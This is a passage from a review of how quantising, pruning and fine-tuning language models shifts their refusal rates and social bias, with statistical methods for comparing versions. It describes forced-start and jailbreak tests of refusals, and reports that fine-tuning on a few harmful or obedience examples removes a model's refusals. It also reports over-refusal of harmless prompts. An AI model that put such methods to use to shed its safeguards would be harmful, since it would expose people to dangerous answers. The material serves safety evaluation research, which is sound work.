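Blagojevich and Sunderland report that Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) found that quantisation shrinks margins roughly in proportion, so *c* is below 1. Their fitted shrinkage predicted the flip rates of 16 models with a median error of one percentage point. Shrinkage can't flip a decision by itself, because half of a positive margin is still positive, but it leaves less room for noise. Khan and Tiwari found almost no shrinkage in their model. Instead, the margins fell by a constant, which was 0.02 at 8 bits, 0.43 at 4 bits and 1.23 at 3 bits. A constant loss flips decisions because any positive margin smaller than the loss becomes negative.

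*HiFA4* (2026) found narrower margins after quantising the attention calculation to 4 bits, even on questions that every version answered correctly. This result would fit either pattern. When Shewale and colleagues added both *c* and *b* to their formula, its predictions of flips improved in only 17 of 30 cases.

Researchers may disagree partly because they measure margins differently. Khan and Tiwari compared the model's original top choice with whichever other option scored highest after rounding. With as many as twelve options, random errors will often raise the score of at least one other option, so the top choice's lead shrinks even though the errors aren't biased towards any option. Felicio compared the same two tokens before and after rounding, and found no overall tendency for the margin to shrink or grow. Under all these accounts, the closest decisions should change first.

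### Comparing two versions prompt by prompt

Evaluators who want to compare refusal rates should send the same prompts to both versions and keep the individual results. In an invented case with 400 harmful prompts, the original refuses 360 and the quantised version 350:

| | Quantised version refuses | Quantised version answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original refuses | 330 | 30 |
| Original answers | 20 | 20 |

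There are 50 flips, and the shift is (30 − 20) / 400, or 2.5 percentage points fewer refusals. Both versions gave the same result on the other 350 prompts, so those prompts don't show which version refuses more often. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends McNemar's test, published in 1947, which uses only the flips. If quantisation had not changed the refusal rate, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Fifty tosses give 30 or more heads about 10 per cent of the time, so this result is weak evidence of a real change.

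A non-significant result of this kind is not evidence that the versions are the same, as *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns. A test on ten prompts would rarely find a difference. To support a claim that the versions behave the same, evaluators need to choose a tolerance, the largest shift they will treat as no difference, and then show that the true shift is smaller. They should choose the tolerance before they see the results, because afterwards they could always find one that the test would pass.

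The next step is to calculate a range of plausible values for the shift. If *b* is the share of prompts that flip one way, *c* the share that flip the other way and *n* the number of prompts, the formula that Kübler and colleagues give for the variance leads to this 90 per cent interval:

(*b* − *c*) ± 1.645 × √( (*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) / *n* )

Here *b* is 0.075 and *c* is 0.05, so the interval runs from about −0.4 to 5.4 points. The test was too small to show either a difference or sameness within a tolerance of 5 points, because the interval includes zero and also extends beyond 5.

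With 1,600 prompts and the same proportions, there are 120 flips one way and 80 the other, and the interval is 1.05 to 3.95 points. The evaluators have now shown both that the quantised version refuses less often and that the shift is within the tolerance. Both can be true because a real difference can be smaller than the one they decided to care about. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), for example, compared models run with and without additional software to guide their reasoning. One kind of software made a statistically significant difference that was still within a tolerance of 2 points.

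Statisticians first developed this sort of test to check whether two formulations of a drug have sufficiently similar effects, according to *Equivalence Testing Under Privacy Constraints* (2026). A 90 per cent interval is the usual choice because the evaluators are making two claims, that the shift is not too far up and that it is not too far down, and the interval allows a 5 per cent chance of error for each.

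Pairing makes the test more precise. Treating the 360 and 350 refusals as results from two unrelated sets of prompts would widen the interval from 2.9 points either side to 3.7. The gain is larger when scores are near 50 per cent and flips are rare. Kübler and colleagues calculate that ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2 when two models are each right about half the time and differ on 10 per cent of the items.

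Singh provides a formula for planning such a test. With a flip rate *p* and a tolerance *t*, the number of prompts required is

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *p* / *t*²

For the median flip rate of 12 per cent and a tolerance of 2 points, the formula gives 1,855 prompts. Halving the tolerance quadruples that number. Singh intends the formula to give an 80 per cent chance of success when the true shift is zero, but its result looks too low. The interval can extend beyond the tolerance at either end, and the formula allows for only one of them. With 1,855 prompts the real chance is about 60 per cent, and reaching 80 per cent would take about 2,570. Any true shift raises the number further, because it uses up part of the tolerance.

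Few developers do anything like this. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None came with a numerical tolerance set in advance or the item-by-item results a reader would need to run the test.

The comparison also needs to separate the effects of the modification from ordinary variation. Kübler and colleagues point out that answers often flip even when the weights stay the same, so evaluators should run the original model twice to get a baseline flip rate.

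### Rare harms

Some failures are so serious that the acceptable rate is close to zero, and comparing two rates is then of little use. If neither version fails in 300 trials, there are no flips, and the interval formula gives a range from zero to zero. That range is too narrow, because a longer test might well have found a failure.

A different calculation gives a sensible limit. If a model fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For *p* = 1 per cent, this is about 0.05. Seeing no failures in 300 trials therefore rules out failure rates above roughly 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but it doesn't rule out lower rates. Khan and Tiwari use the same limit for flips, and add that the test items should not have been used to choose the compression method. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number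 of trials, so ruling out rates above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

Very large differences between versions can go undetected. Suppose the original model gives usable instructions for a weapon once in 20,000 attempts and the quantised version once in 200. The quantised version fails a hundred times as often, yet it would still complete a 300-trial test without a failure about 22 per cent of the time.

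### What a safety evaluation needs

Evaluators don't need two versions of a model to produce the same text, because a refusal counts as a refusal however it is worded. Even an unmodified model produces different text when it moves between two 16-bit formats.

The same rate is closer to what they need, since most evaluations report a rate. It is enough if the prompts are a fair sample of what users ask and all failures are about equally bad, but safety tests usually meet neither condition. A modified model that starts explaining how to make a nerve agent and stops explaining how to pick a lock has the same refusal rate but is more dangerous. Someone looking for a harmful answer can also try many prompts and needs only one to work, so new refusals don't make up for lost ones.

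A fixed tolerance can mislead too. *Safety Under Scaffolding* notes that a 2-point difference means something different at a score of 98 per cent than at 70. If a model refuses 98 per cent of harmful requests, a 2-point drop doubles the number it answers.

Requiring the same decision on every prompt would solve the problem of the nerve agent, but it is too strict. In Blagojevich and Sunderland's tests, just restarting the engine changed some of the choices. A modified model would also fail this requirement if it refused a dangerous request that the original had answered.

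A better standard would require the rate to stay within a tolerance, with separate limits for the most serious categories, and would have someone read the modified version's reply to every prompt that only the original refused. This reading is needed because automatic judges make mistakes, as Kadadekar's manual review showed. In the invented case with 1,600 prompts, it would mean reading 120 replies, perhaps an afternoon's work.

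## Measured changes in refusal and bias after quantisation

Researchers who compare refusals before and after quantisation still disagree about whether it makes models less safe. *Q-resafe* (2025) found that models became less safe whether they were quantised after training or during it. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) found that most 4-bit models resisted harmful requests at least as well as the originals. In other studies, safety fell, rose or stayed the same, depending on the model and the method. Different test questions and judges explain some of these differences, but even two 4-bit copies of the same model can change in different ways.

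### Losses that depend on the model and the method

In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) examined 66 quantised versions of four models and found no method that was consistently the safest. They took 1,067 provocative questions from an older safety test, keeping only those that a language model had rated as likely to be refused. Five linguists then read the replies of four versions of Llama 3.1 8B without knowing the order of the versions.

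The linguists rated 7.4 per cent of the original model's replies unsafe, compared with 7.8 per cent for a 4-bit version made with a method called QUIK and 13.5 per cent for a 2-bit version made with another method, QuIP#. A further 6.3 per cent of the QuIP# version's replies were gibberish or repetition. Another language model, whose ratings had matched the linguists' on 92 per cent of replies, judged the remaining versions. The table gives the percentage of replies that this model rated safe.

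| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| 4-bit, AWQ | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| 4-bit, QUIK | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| 4-bit, QuIP# | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| 2-bit, QuIP# | 84.3 | 70.1 |
| 2-bit, AQLM | 89.0 | 77.9 |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. The number of bits also did not reliably predict safety, since Llama was safer at 2 bits with AQLM than at 4 bits with QuIP#.

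Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026), in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, used GPTQ to make 8-bit and 4-bit copies of five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, three of them trained on medical text. They sent each version 450 harmful medical requests. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate fell from 37.3 to 30.7 per cent, which is about 30 fewer refusals. The rate for Meditron-7B, a medical model, fell from 10.2 to 7.3 per cent, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose slightly.

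The paper reports these changes as losses of 17.8 and 28.3 per cent relative to each model's starting rate. Meditron's 28.3 per cent is about 13 requests. Twagirayezu and Mitra also conclude that Qwen's 4-bit copy answered about one in six of the requests that the original had refused. But they compared only the totals, which give the net loss, so more refusals may have become answers, partly offset by answers that became refusals. A program counted the refusals by searching for keywords, and Twagirayezu and Mitra suspect that it misclassified some replies from Meditron and Llama.

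The result for Qwen is still informative, because the same 4-bit copy kept almost all of its accuracy on medical exam questions. Someone who checked only its medical knowledge would have missed the change in refusals. The paper also reports that this copy's score on emergency cases fell from 0.289 to 0.212. This drop looks more worrying, but it comes from 19 conversations in which the model graded its own answers, and Twagirayezu and Mitra treat it as preliminary.

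They also found that the calibration text can matter a great deal. A 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B calibrated on general text from Wikipedia answered 53.1 per cent of one set of exam questions correctly, about the same as the original. A copy calibrated on questions from the same exam scored 26.9 per cent, hardly better than guessing among four options. The two copies had the same format, method and number of bits.

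### Temperature and rounding together

In the largest of the refusal studies, Prasad and Pal tested nine models from six families in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions at six temperatures, and had six other models judge about 322,000 replies. Their main measure was the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. In seven of the nine models, the 4-bit version's rate was no higher than the original's. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model before quantisation, whose rate rose from 18.5 to 36.0 per cent.

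This is good evidence that 4-bit rounding does not always weaken refusals. It is weaker evidence about 4-bit models in general, because all the 4-bit versions were made with one method, AWQ. In tests by Kharinaev and colleagues, AWQ lowered Mistral's safety score by 1.7 points, while QUIK lowered it by 8.4. Prasad and Pal made their 8-bit versions with a different method, GPTQ, so their comparison of 8-bit and 4-bit versions also partly compares the two methods.

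Raising the temperature had a larger effect than quantisation, though mostly on individual verdicts. At a temperature of 1, the rate at which verdicts changed reached 53 per cent for the least stable models, even where the average attack success rate had moved only a little. Quantisation and higher temperature did not systematically worsen each other's effects.

Refusals vary in this way even without quantisation. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) repeatedly sent 876 prompts to four models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts on which the verdict changed between runs rose from 5.1 per cent at a temperature of 0 to 23.6 per cent at 1. A study that compares one reply from each version therefore needs a baseline flip rate, as Kübler and colleagues recommend.

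### An 8-bit copy as the control

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, used 8-bit copies to measure how often verdicts flip when a model has changed very little. An 8-bit copy gives ordinary text almost exactly the same probability as the original does. Kaya tested Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, mainly in the default 4-bit format of mlx-lm, a tool for running models on Apple computers. This format uses round-to-nearest in groups of 64 weights. All the models used greedy decoding, and another language model judged the replies. Kaya wrote down the main tests before collecting data for them, but in a private record rather than a public registry.

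The tests used two settings. In the forced start, the model received one of 562 harmful requests and the opening words of a compliant reply, then continued the reply. This measures how easily someone can bypass a refusal. In the free start, the model wrote the whole reply to a jailbreak prompt, which is a request disguised to get round a refusal. Kaya explored this setting with 200 prompts and then ran the real test on 400 new ones.

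Running the unchanged original twice gave identical text every time. The 8-bit copies matched the original's text on only 7 to 35 per cent of the forced-start prompts, depending on the model, and the judge's verdict changed on 3 to 10 per cent of those prompts. The verdicts changed in both directions, so the overall rates moved by only about one percentage point, which is no more than chance would produce. The number of changed verdicts alone therefore does not show that 8-bit rounding changes a model's safety.

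Quantising to 4 bits produced about twice as many flips, and in two cases the flips no longer cancelled out. The table gives the shift from the original to the 4-bit copy in percentage points. A positive number means the 4-bit copy complied with the prompt more often.

| Setting | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

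Only the changes of 6.2 and 10.3 percentage points are statistically significant. In the forced start, Qwen2.5-3B's share of harmful replies rose from 18.0 to 24.2 per cent after quantisation. The quantised model gave harmful replies to 68 requests where the original had not, and the reverse happened for 33. In the free start, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0 per cent of the prompts at 16 bits and 34.8 per cent at 4 bits. Of the 67 prompts where the outcome changed, 54 changed from compliance to refusal. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a million tries.

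Testing on new prompts weakened the evidence that quantisation had made Qwen3-4B less safe. The 4-bit copy complied 10 points more often than the original on the first 200 prompts, but only 3.8 points more often on the 400 new ones. The smaller difference was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. Llama's shift also shrank, from 14.5 points to 10.3, but remained clear.

The size of Qwen2.5-3B's shift is less certain than its direction. Kaya read 800 of the forced-start replies without knowing which version had produced them, and estimated the shift at 19.4 points, with a plausible range from 6 to 33. Much of the difference between this estimate and the judge's seems to come from replies cut off at the 128-token limit. Many of these opened like a refusal, then began to comply before the cutoff. Kaya counted them as harmful if the model had clearly begun to deliver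 what the user wanted, whereas the judge tended to count them only if they contained the harmful content itself.

### Why fewer harmful answers did not mean a safer model

Compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 10 points in Llama's 4-bit copy, which could mean that it had become better at recognising harm. To test this, Kaya also sent it harmless requests. It refused plainly worded ones about as often as the original did (16.8 per cent against 17.2), but it refused 15.2 per cent of those written in the style of a jailbreak, compared with 9.5 per cent for the original.

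So the quantised copy appears to have become more likely to refuse prompts written in a certain style. Some of the requests it newly refuses are legitimate but happen to resemble jailbreaks. This comparison used only 210 prompts and was not in the registered plan, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Still, it counts against the idea that quantisation made the model safer. Evaluators who measure only refusals of harmful requests would record the same change as an improvement.

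Qwen3-4B changed in the opposite direction, and its refusal rate on the harmless jailbreak-style requests fell from 21.0 to 12.4 per cent. If anything, that is an improvement for users, provided the small rise in its compliance with harmful ones was due to chance.

### Reversed, shuffled and random errors

Rounding to 4 bits is one of many ways to change a model's weights by a given amount. Refusals might be fragile enough that any change of that size would shift them, in a direction that depends only on the model. Studies would then get different results because they tested different models. Or the outcome might depend on which weights the rounding raises and which it lowers.

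Kaya separated these two explanations by altering the original weights in other ways. If *W* stands for an array of original weights and *Ŵ* for the same array after rounding, the rounding error is *E* = *Ŵ* − *W*. The altered models used:

- The mirrored error, *W* − *E*, which lowers every weight that rounding had raised and raises every weight it had lowered.
- Shuffled errors, which keep the same error values within each group of 64 but assign them to different weights.
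- Gaussian errors, which are random numbers from a bell curve, scaled so that each row of the array changes by the same total amount.
- Scaled errors, *W* + *aE*, with *a* equal to ½ or 2.

The three-weight model, whose weights of 0.12, −0.08 and 0.33 were rounded to 0.10, −0.10 and 0.35, shows why these can differ. For the inputs (1, 1, −0.1), rounding lowered its refusal score from 0.007 to −0.035, so it complied. Errors of the same size can have other effects. Reversing the sign of each error gives weights of 0.14, −0.06 and 0.31 and a score of 0.049, a firmer refusal than the original's. Reordering the errors to −0.02, +0.02 and −0.02 gives a score of 0.009, close to the original's.

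The full-sized models behaved much the same way. The table gives the shift in percentage points for the two cases where the 4-bit copy changed.

| Change to the original weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirrored error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled error, three tries | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian error, three tries | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
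| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The six shuffled and random changes produced an average shift of +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, both close to zero. Mirroring the error reversed the sign of the shift in both models. Scaling the error changed behaviour almost in proportion, by about +4.6 points per unit of error for Qwen and −7.2 for Llama. Kaya concludes that the specific rounding error determines the direction of each shift, not a general tendency of the model.

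This conclusion is convincing for Qwen and a little less so for Llama. Neither mirrored model alone differs significantly from its original, although each differs clearly from the 4-bit copy. Llama's shuffled errors all lowered compliance, by 4.8 points on average, nearly half of the real shift. Kaya calculates that up to a third of Llama's change does not depend on the sign of the error. Six random trials are also too few to show the full range of effects a random error can have. One of the Gaussian errors raised Llama's compliance by 6.5 points, so chance can evidently produce a shift of that size.

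The usual quick check of a quantised model is whether it still gives ordinary text the same probability. With half the rounding error applied to Llama, the average token in the original model's harmless replies became only about 0.5 per cent less likely, too little for most people to notice. Yet the modified model's compliance rate on the jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 percentage points. No quantisation tool produces a half-sized error like this one. But the result weakens the case for skipping a retest, because it shows that a change too small for the quick check can still affect refusals.

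Damage to the model's general ability doesn't explain the shifts either. Kaya measured the same quantity, loss of probability, for every format. MXFP4, another 4-bit format, had the largest loss in all three models, but it did not shift Qwen2.5-3B in the forced start. In the default format, Llama had the smallest loss of the three models, about 4 per cent per token, but the largest shift.

Margins could plausibly explain these results, though Kaya did not measure them. Random errors largely cancel out, but a specific rounding error could push most of the close decisions on one kind of prompt in the same direction, as the constant does in the formula for new margins. That direction would then vary from file to file. This would fit the reversal when the error is mirrored, and researchers who measured a loss of margin in one quantised model and none in another could both be right.

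### Two copies of the same model

If the specific error matters, different 4-bit methods should shift the same model differently. They did for Llama in the free start, where GPTQ gave a shift of −5.2 points and AWQ gave +1.0, which is not significant. For Qwen2.5-3B in the forced start, AWQ gave +4.8 points, close to the default format's shift.

llama.cpp's Q4_K_M shifted neither model significantly, although it flipped 15.8 per cent of the verdicts for Qwen and 11.5 per cent for Llama. It does use slightly more bits, about 5 per weight against 4.5. But an mlx-lm format with the same 5 bits per weight still shifted Qwen by 4.1 points. Q4_K_M also came out well in Kadadekar's larger audit, *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026), where it never changed refusals by more than 3 points. This is encouraging for the many people who use that format, but Kaya found nothing that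 predicts which copies will shift and advises testing each one against its original.

Kaya also looked for an explanation in the models' internal states. Earlier research found that refusal in such models depends largely on a single direction in the internal state, a pattern of values that grows stronger before a refusal. In both models, the real rounding error moved the state along this direction as expected, towards compliance in Qwen and towards refusal in Llama. But it also did so in settings where the behaviour had not changed, and several altered models moved almost as far without complying any more often.

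One possible reason is that recognising danger and refusing are separate steps. Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, point out that a model may recognise a request as dangerous and answer it anyway, so the reply alone doesn't show whether rounding damaged the recognition or only the refusal. They propose measuring recognition directly, by reading which words a model is ready to produce before it writes its first token. They tested six models at 16, 8 and 4 bits and found that the effect of rounding differed between them.

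### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

All of these studies test whether a model refuses. Ferrara looked for stereotypes in the answers to ordinary questions, a kind of harm that a refusal test cannot find. One prompt comes from a landlord whose tenants, some of them students and some middle-aged, are behind on the rent. Another asks whether to keep a strict schedule at workshops in Lisbon and Havana. A model may generalise about students or Cubans in its answer, although neither prompt asks it to.

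*QuantiBias* applies 320 prompts of this kind, in eight languages, to versions of Qwen3.6-27B that average between 5.2 and 1.1 bits per weight. It also runs the usual short tests. At every level of quantisation, the model refused 98 per cent of openly harmful requests and chose the unbiased option in about 97 per cent of multiple-choice questions about social groups. Its score on a test of general knowledge fell noticeably only at 1 bit, from 95.2 to 87.7 per cent.

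The open-ended answers were much worse. Claude Sonnet 5, as an independent judge, found a stereotype in 23.8 per cent of the 4-bit version's answers and about 27 per cent of those from two more heavily compressed versions. One Russian answer from the 1-bit version included the claim that studies show women have more developed emotional intelligence, which was absent from the 4-bit version's answer.

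The measured effect of compression on stereotyping depends on which model judges the answers. Ferrara first used a small model, Qwen3-8B, because it was fast. With that judge, the share of answers containing stereotypes nearly doubled, from 4.2 per cent at 4 bits to 5.3 per cent in the middle version and 7.8 per cent at 1 bit. With Claude as the judge, the share was much higher throughout and almost flat. In a smaller comparison of five model families, chance could explain every change between 8 bits and 2 bits with either judge. Ferrara therefore treats the increase with compression as provisional.

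These results don't fully support the paper's opening statement that increased bias is quantisation's main side effect. Claude's three rates all come from quantised versions, so they show that short tests miss many stereotypes, but not that quantisation caused them. The 1-bit version was also made by a different process than the 4-bit one, which makes it harder to attribute a difference between them to the number of bits. Ferrara suggests that bias rises because the calibration text used in quantisation contains nothing about avoiding it. This is true of most calibration text, but these results don't establish that quantisation increases bias.

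The finding about short tests is better supported, and a result from Kharinaev and colleagues is consistent with it. They tested a copy of Llama 3.1 8B after someone had deliberately removed most of its tendency to refuse. In written replies, its safety score was 63.3 per cent, compared with 93.1 for the original. On a multiple-choice test about safety, both scored 73.9. A model may pick the safe answer from a list and still not give it when it writes freely. Its training data may also have included well-known test questions, as *QuantiBias* notes.

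Reasoning before answering roughly halved the rate of stereotypes in Qwen but made no difference in Gemma-4-31B, the other large model in the study. Ferrara therefore warns that a remedy that works on one model may not work on another.

### Bias that moves between groups

For *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) made 50 quantised versions of ten models with between 0.5 and 14 billion weights, and compared them with the originals. They collected 5.1 million answers to 13 sets of questions about social bias.

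Total bias scores changed significantly in 11.4 per cent of the study's comparisons, and increases were about as common as decreases. This may explain why earlier studies of quantisation and bias reached conflicting conclusions. Individual answers changed far more than the totals did. In one set of conversations, 21 per cent of answers switched between biased and unbiased even though the total score did not change significantly.

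As with other decisions, uncertain answers changed most. Models changed them 10 to 20 per cent of the time in most of the tests, but usually changed confident answers less than 2 per cent of the time. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) reports an effect that looks more one-sided. According to the summary in *QuantiBias*, rounding to 3 bits made 6 to 21 per cent of previously unbiased answers stereotypical. But that figure covers only answers that were unbiased before rounding, so it cannot show improvement in the biased ones, some of which probably did improve.

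Flips that cancel out in total may not cancel out for each group of people. Hua and colleagues combined the results of all the quantised versions of Qwen 2.5 14B on one multiple-choice test. Biased answers about short people fell by 10.3 percentage points, while those about men rose by 7. The paper also describes a fall of 14.1 points and a rise of 18.6 as changes within the same model, but its detailed results attribute them to two different models, one of which has only half a billion weights. The largest swings are also likely to be partly due to chance, because there are so many groups and versions to choose from.

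For the open-ended tests, Hua and colleagues used Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. When they checked its classifications, only about half of the changes in some of the tests were real, so they call their flip rates for those tests upper bounds. The multiple-choice results don't have this problem.

Rounding to 8 bits changed the total scores significantly in only about 2 per cent of cases, compared with 9 to 13 per cent for the four 4-bit methods. This agrees with the refusal studies. None of Kaya's 8-bit copies changed a rate significantly after correction for multiple tests, and Twagirayezu and Mitra found that 8-bit copies lost at most 1.9 per cent of their score on any multiple-choice medical test. Someone with enough memory for an 8-bit copy has good reason to prefer it to a 4-bit one, because an evaluation run at 16 bits is more likely to hold for it.

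### Small models and automated judges

Most of this evidence comes from models much smaller than those most people use over the internet. Kaya's models had 3 or 4 billion weights, and the medical models had 7 or 8 billion. Quantisation might affect larger models less. Among the reward models that Shewale and colleagues tested, the larger ones had fewer close decisions, and in Prasad and Pal's tests the model that was weakest to begin with showed the clearest damage. But Hua and colleagues found no consistent advantage for larger models, at least up to 14 billion weights.

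The largest models with comparable results have about 70 billion weights. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested eleven models with between 3.8 and 72 billion weights on 1,894 prompts. They left the weights unchanged and rounded the key-value cache, which stores a model's intermediate results about the text so far. Many providers now round the cache by default. Mistral-7B lost 15.2 per cent of its refusals while its perplexity hardly changed. The precision at which refusals collapsed differed by as much as four bits between model families, so Xu and colleagues conclude that no setting is safe for all of them.

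Outside researchers cannot run such comparisons on the leading commercial models, because they don't have the weights and usually don't know what precision a company runs them at. These results also don't cover the 4-bit models that developers train with the rounding included, such as Google's versions of Gemma 4. Kaya names this as a gap.

The tests are also limited in the languages they cover. Those by Kharinaev and colleagues and by Hua and colleagues are in English. *QuantiBias* covers eight languages, but only widely spoken ones, and part of its material is machine-translated. Ferrara mentions other research in which quantised models failed more often outside English, which would be a reason to test refusals in other languages.

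The dependence on automated judges may be the hardest problem to fix, since nobody can read hundreds of thousands of replies. Two judges put the rate of stereotypes in the same answers at about 4 and 24 per cent. A judge's leniency matters less when evaluators compare two versions of a model, because it applies to both, but it doesn't always cancel out. Kaya's judge, itself a 4-bit copy of a larger Qwen model, missed many harmful replies that had broken off early. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B had written more of these than it appeared from the judge's figures, so the judge's estimate of the shift was about a third of Kaya's own estimate.

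## Pruned, distilled and fine-tuned versions

A quantised copy approximates the original's weights, but many of the files people download come from larger changes. Developers remove parts of a network, train it on new examples, merge it with another model, or use its output to train a different one. The table orders these changes roughly by how much of the original they leave in place.

| Change | What stays the same | What can change | Limit on the change in a weight |
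|---|---|---|---|
| Converting the file format | Every weight, if the number format stays the same | The template and default settings stored with the weights | No change |
| Quantising | The network's layout, and each weight approximately | Nearly every weight, slightly | Half a step with round-to-nearest, sometimes more with GPTQ |
| Pruning | The weights that remain | Some weights become zero, or whole layers disappear | The size of the removed weight |
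| Fine-tuning | The layout and the starting point | Any weight | No fixed limit |
| Merging | The layout | Every weight becomes a mixture of several models' weights | In a plain average, the result lies between the models' weights |
| Distilling | Possibly nothing | Everything, including the number of layers | Often no matching weight to compare |

A quantised copy tends to behave like its original because each weight changes only slightly and the errors usually have no preferred direction. Pruning weakens the first reason, because a removed weight may be large. Fine-tuning undermines the second, because training determines the direction of every change. A distilled model's weights may have no counterparts in the original to compare them with.

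### Removing weights

To prune single weights, software gives each one an importance score and sets the lowest-scoring ones to zero until it has removed a chosen share, such as half. Magnitude pruning simply uses the size of the weight. Wanda, a popular method, also considers the input that the weight multiplies, measured on sample text:

importance = |weight| × typical size of its input

The three-weight model's weights were 0.12, −0.08 and 0.33. If the first two inputs typically have a size of 1 and the third a size of 0.1, the importance scores are 0.12, 0.08 and 0.033. Wanda therefore removes the third weight, although it is the largest. For the inputs (1, 1, −0.1), the refusal score rises from 0.007 to 0.04, and the model still refuses. But for the unusual inputs (0, 1, 1), the score falls from 0.25 to −0.08, and the model complies. Rounding to the nearest level could have changed that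 score by at most 0.05.

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, pruned three models and asked them 12,148 questions about people, each with a text that gives too little information to answer it. The correct choice is "unknown", and random guessing among the three options would produce the stereotyped answer a third of the time. Removing half of Mistral 7B's weights with the pruning method Wanda raised perplexity by only 3.5 per cent, but increased the share of stereotyped answers from 28.2 to 51.9 per cent.

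Rath and Maliakkal present this as a general paradox of clever pruning, but it occurred in only one of the three models. The same cut left the share of stereotyped answers almost unchanged in Gemma-2-9B and Phi-3.5-mini. With 70 per cent of the weights removed, all three models gave stereotyped answers 33 to 41 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing. They also conclude that pruning is a much greater risk than quantisation, because 47 to 59 per cent of previously unbiased items became biased, far more than in studies of quantisation. But this compares a 70 per cent cut with ordinary rounding. With 50 per cent of the weights removed, 1.3 per cent of these items became biased in Gemma, 7.9 per cent in Phi and 41.1 per cent in Mistral.

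Zeroing scattered weights also saved no storage or time on the hardware they tried, whereas removing whole layers saves both. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) took four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights and removed the layers that changed their input least. Removing an eighth to a quarter of the layers cut the share of 100 unsafe prompts that the models refused from 66–97 per cent to 29–51 per cent. The models also lost nearly all their ability to do maths or call tools, so some of the replies not counted as refusals may be gibberish. A program counted refusals by searching for set phrases, and nobody checked whether the other replies were harmful.

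Developers usually follow such a cut with "healing", a short round of further training. Dhoka and colleagues used text written by the unpruned model for this, and the results depended heavily on whether the text included safety examples. The original Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97 per cent of unsafe prompts and 51 per cent of harmless ones. Healing with some safety examples brought the over-refusal back, at 59 per cent of harmless prompts. Healing without them produced a model that refused 50 per cent of unsafe prompts and 6 per cent of harmless ones. A score that averages correct behaviour on the two kinds of prompt hardly reflects this change, falling from 73 per cent for the original model to 72 per cent.

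von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, compared pruning with quantisation and distillation. The table gives the percentage of the original's safety score that each version kept. The score combines resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of misuse and willingness to answer harmless requests.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Half the weights pruned, Wanda | 100.7 | 76.7 |
| Half the weights pruned, SparseGPT | 100.9 | 78.3 |
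| 4-bit, AWQ | 98.0 | 93.1 |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | 84.4 | 86.8 |
| 8-bit, SmoothQuant | 101.9 | 96.3 |
| Pruned, then distilled from the original | 84.2 and 86.4 (two versions) | 71.9 |

Across 17 combinations of model and method, retained ability and retained safety had practically no correlation. Llama pruned with Wanda kept its whole safety score even though its score on the GSM8K maths problems fell from 76.8 to 19.5 per cent. Qwen kept most of its maths ability but lost nearly a quarter of its safety score.

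Pruning can also increase refusals, depending on which weights are removed. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) describes a method of removing weights to suppress unsafe replies, which raised the refusal rate on one test from 55.7 to 93.2 per cent.

### Training on new examples

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, each a prompt with the desired reply. The software calculates the probability *p* that the model gives to each token of the reply, and adds these up into a loss:

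*L* = −Σ log *p*

The loss is small when the model would probably have written that reply anyway. The software then works out how a tiny change in each weight *w* would affect the loss, and moves the weight in the direction that reduces it:

new *w* = old *w* − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The software repeats this for the next batch of examples. Nothing in the procedure pulls the weights back towards their original values. If every example shows the model doing as it was asked, many small changes can all make the model more compliant.

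Qi and colleagues drew attention to the danger of fine-tuning in 2023. According to Le (2026), in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, they needed only ten harmful examples to raise GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 1.8 to 91.8 per cent. Training the model to be an "Absolutely Obedient Agent", using examples with no harmful content, led to a rate of 87.3 per cent. They also found that ordinary training data could weaken refusals. Other researchers later suggested that a minority of examples caused this, by pushing the weights in much the same direction as harmful data would.

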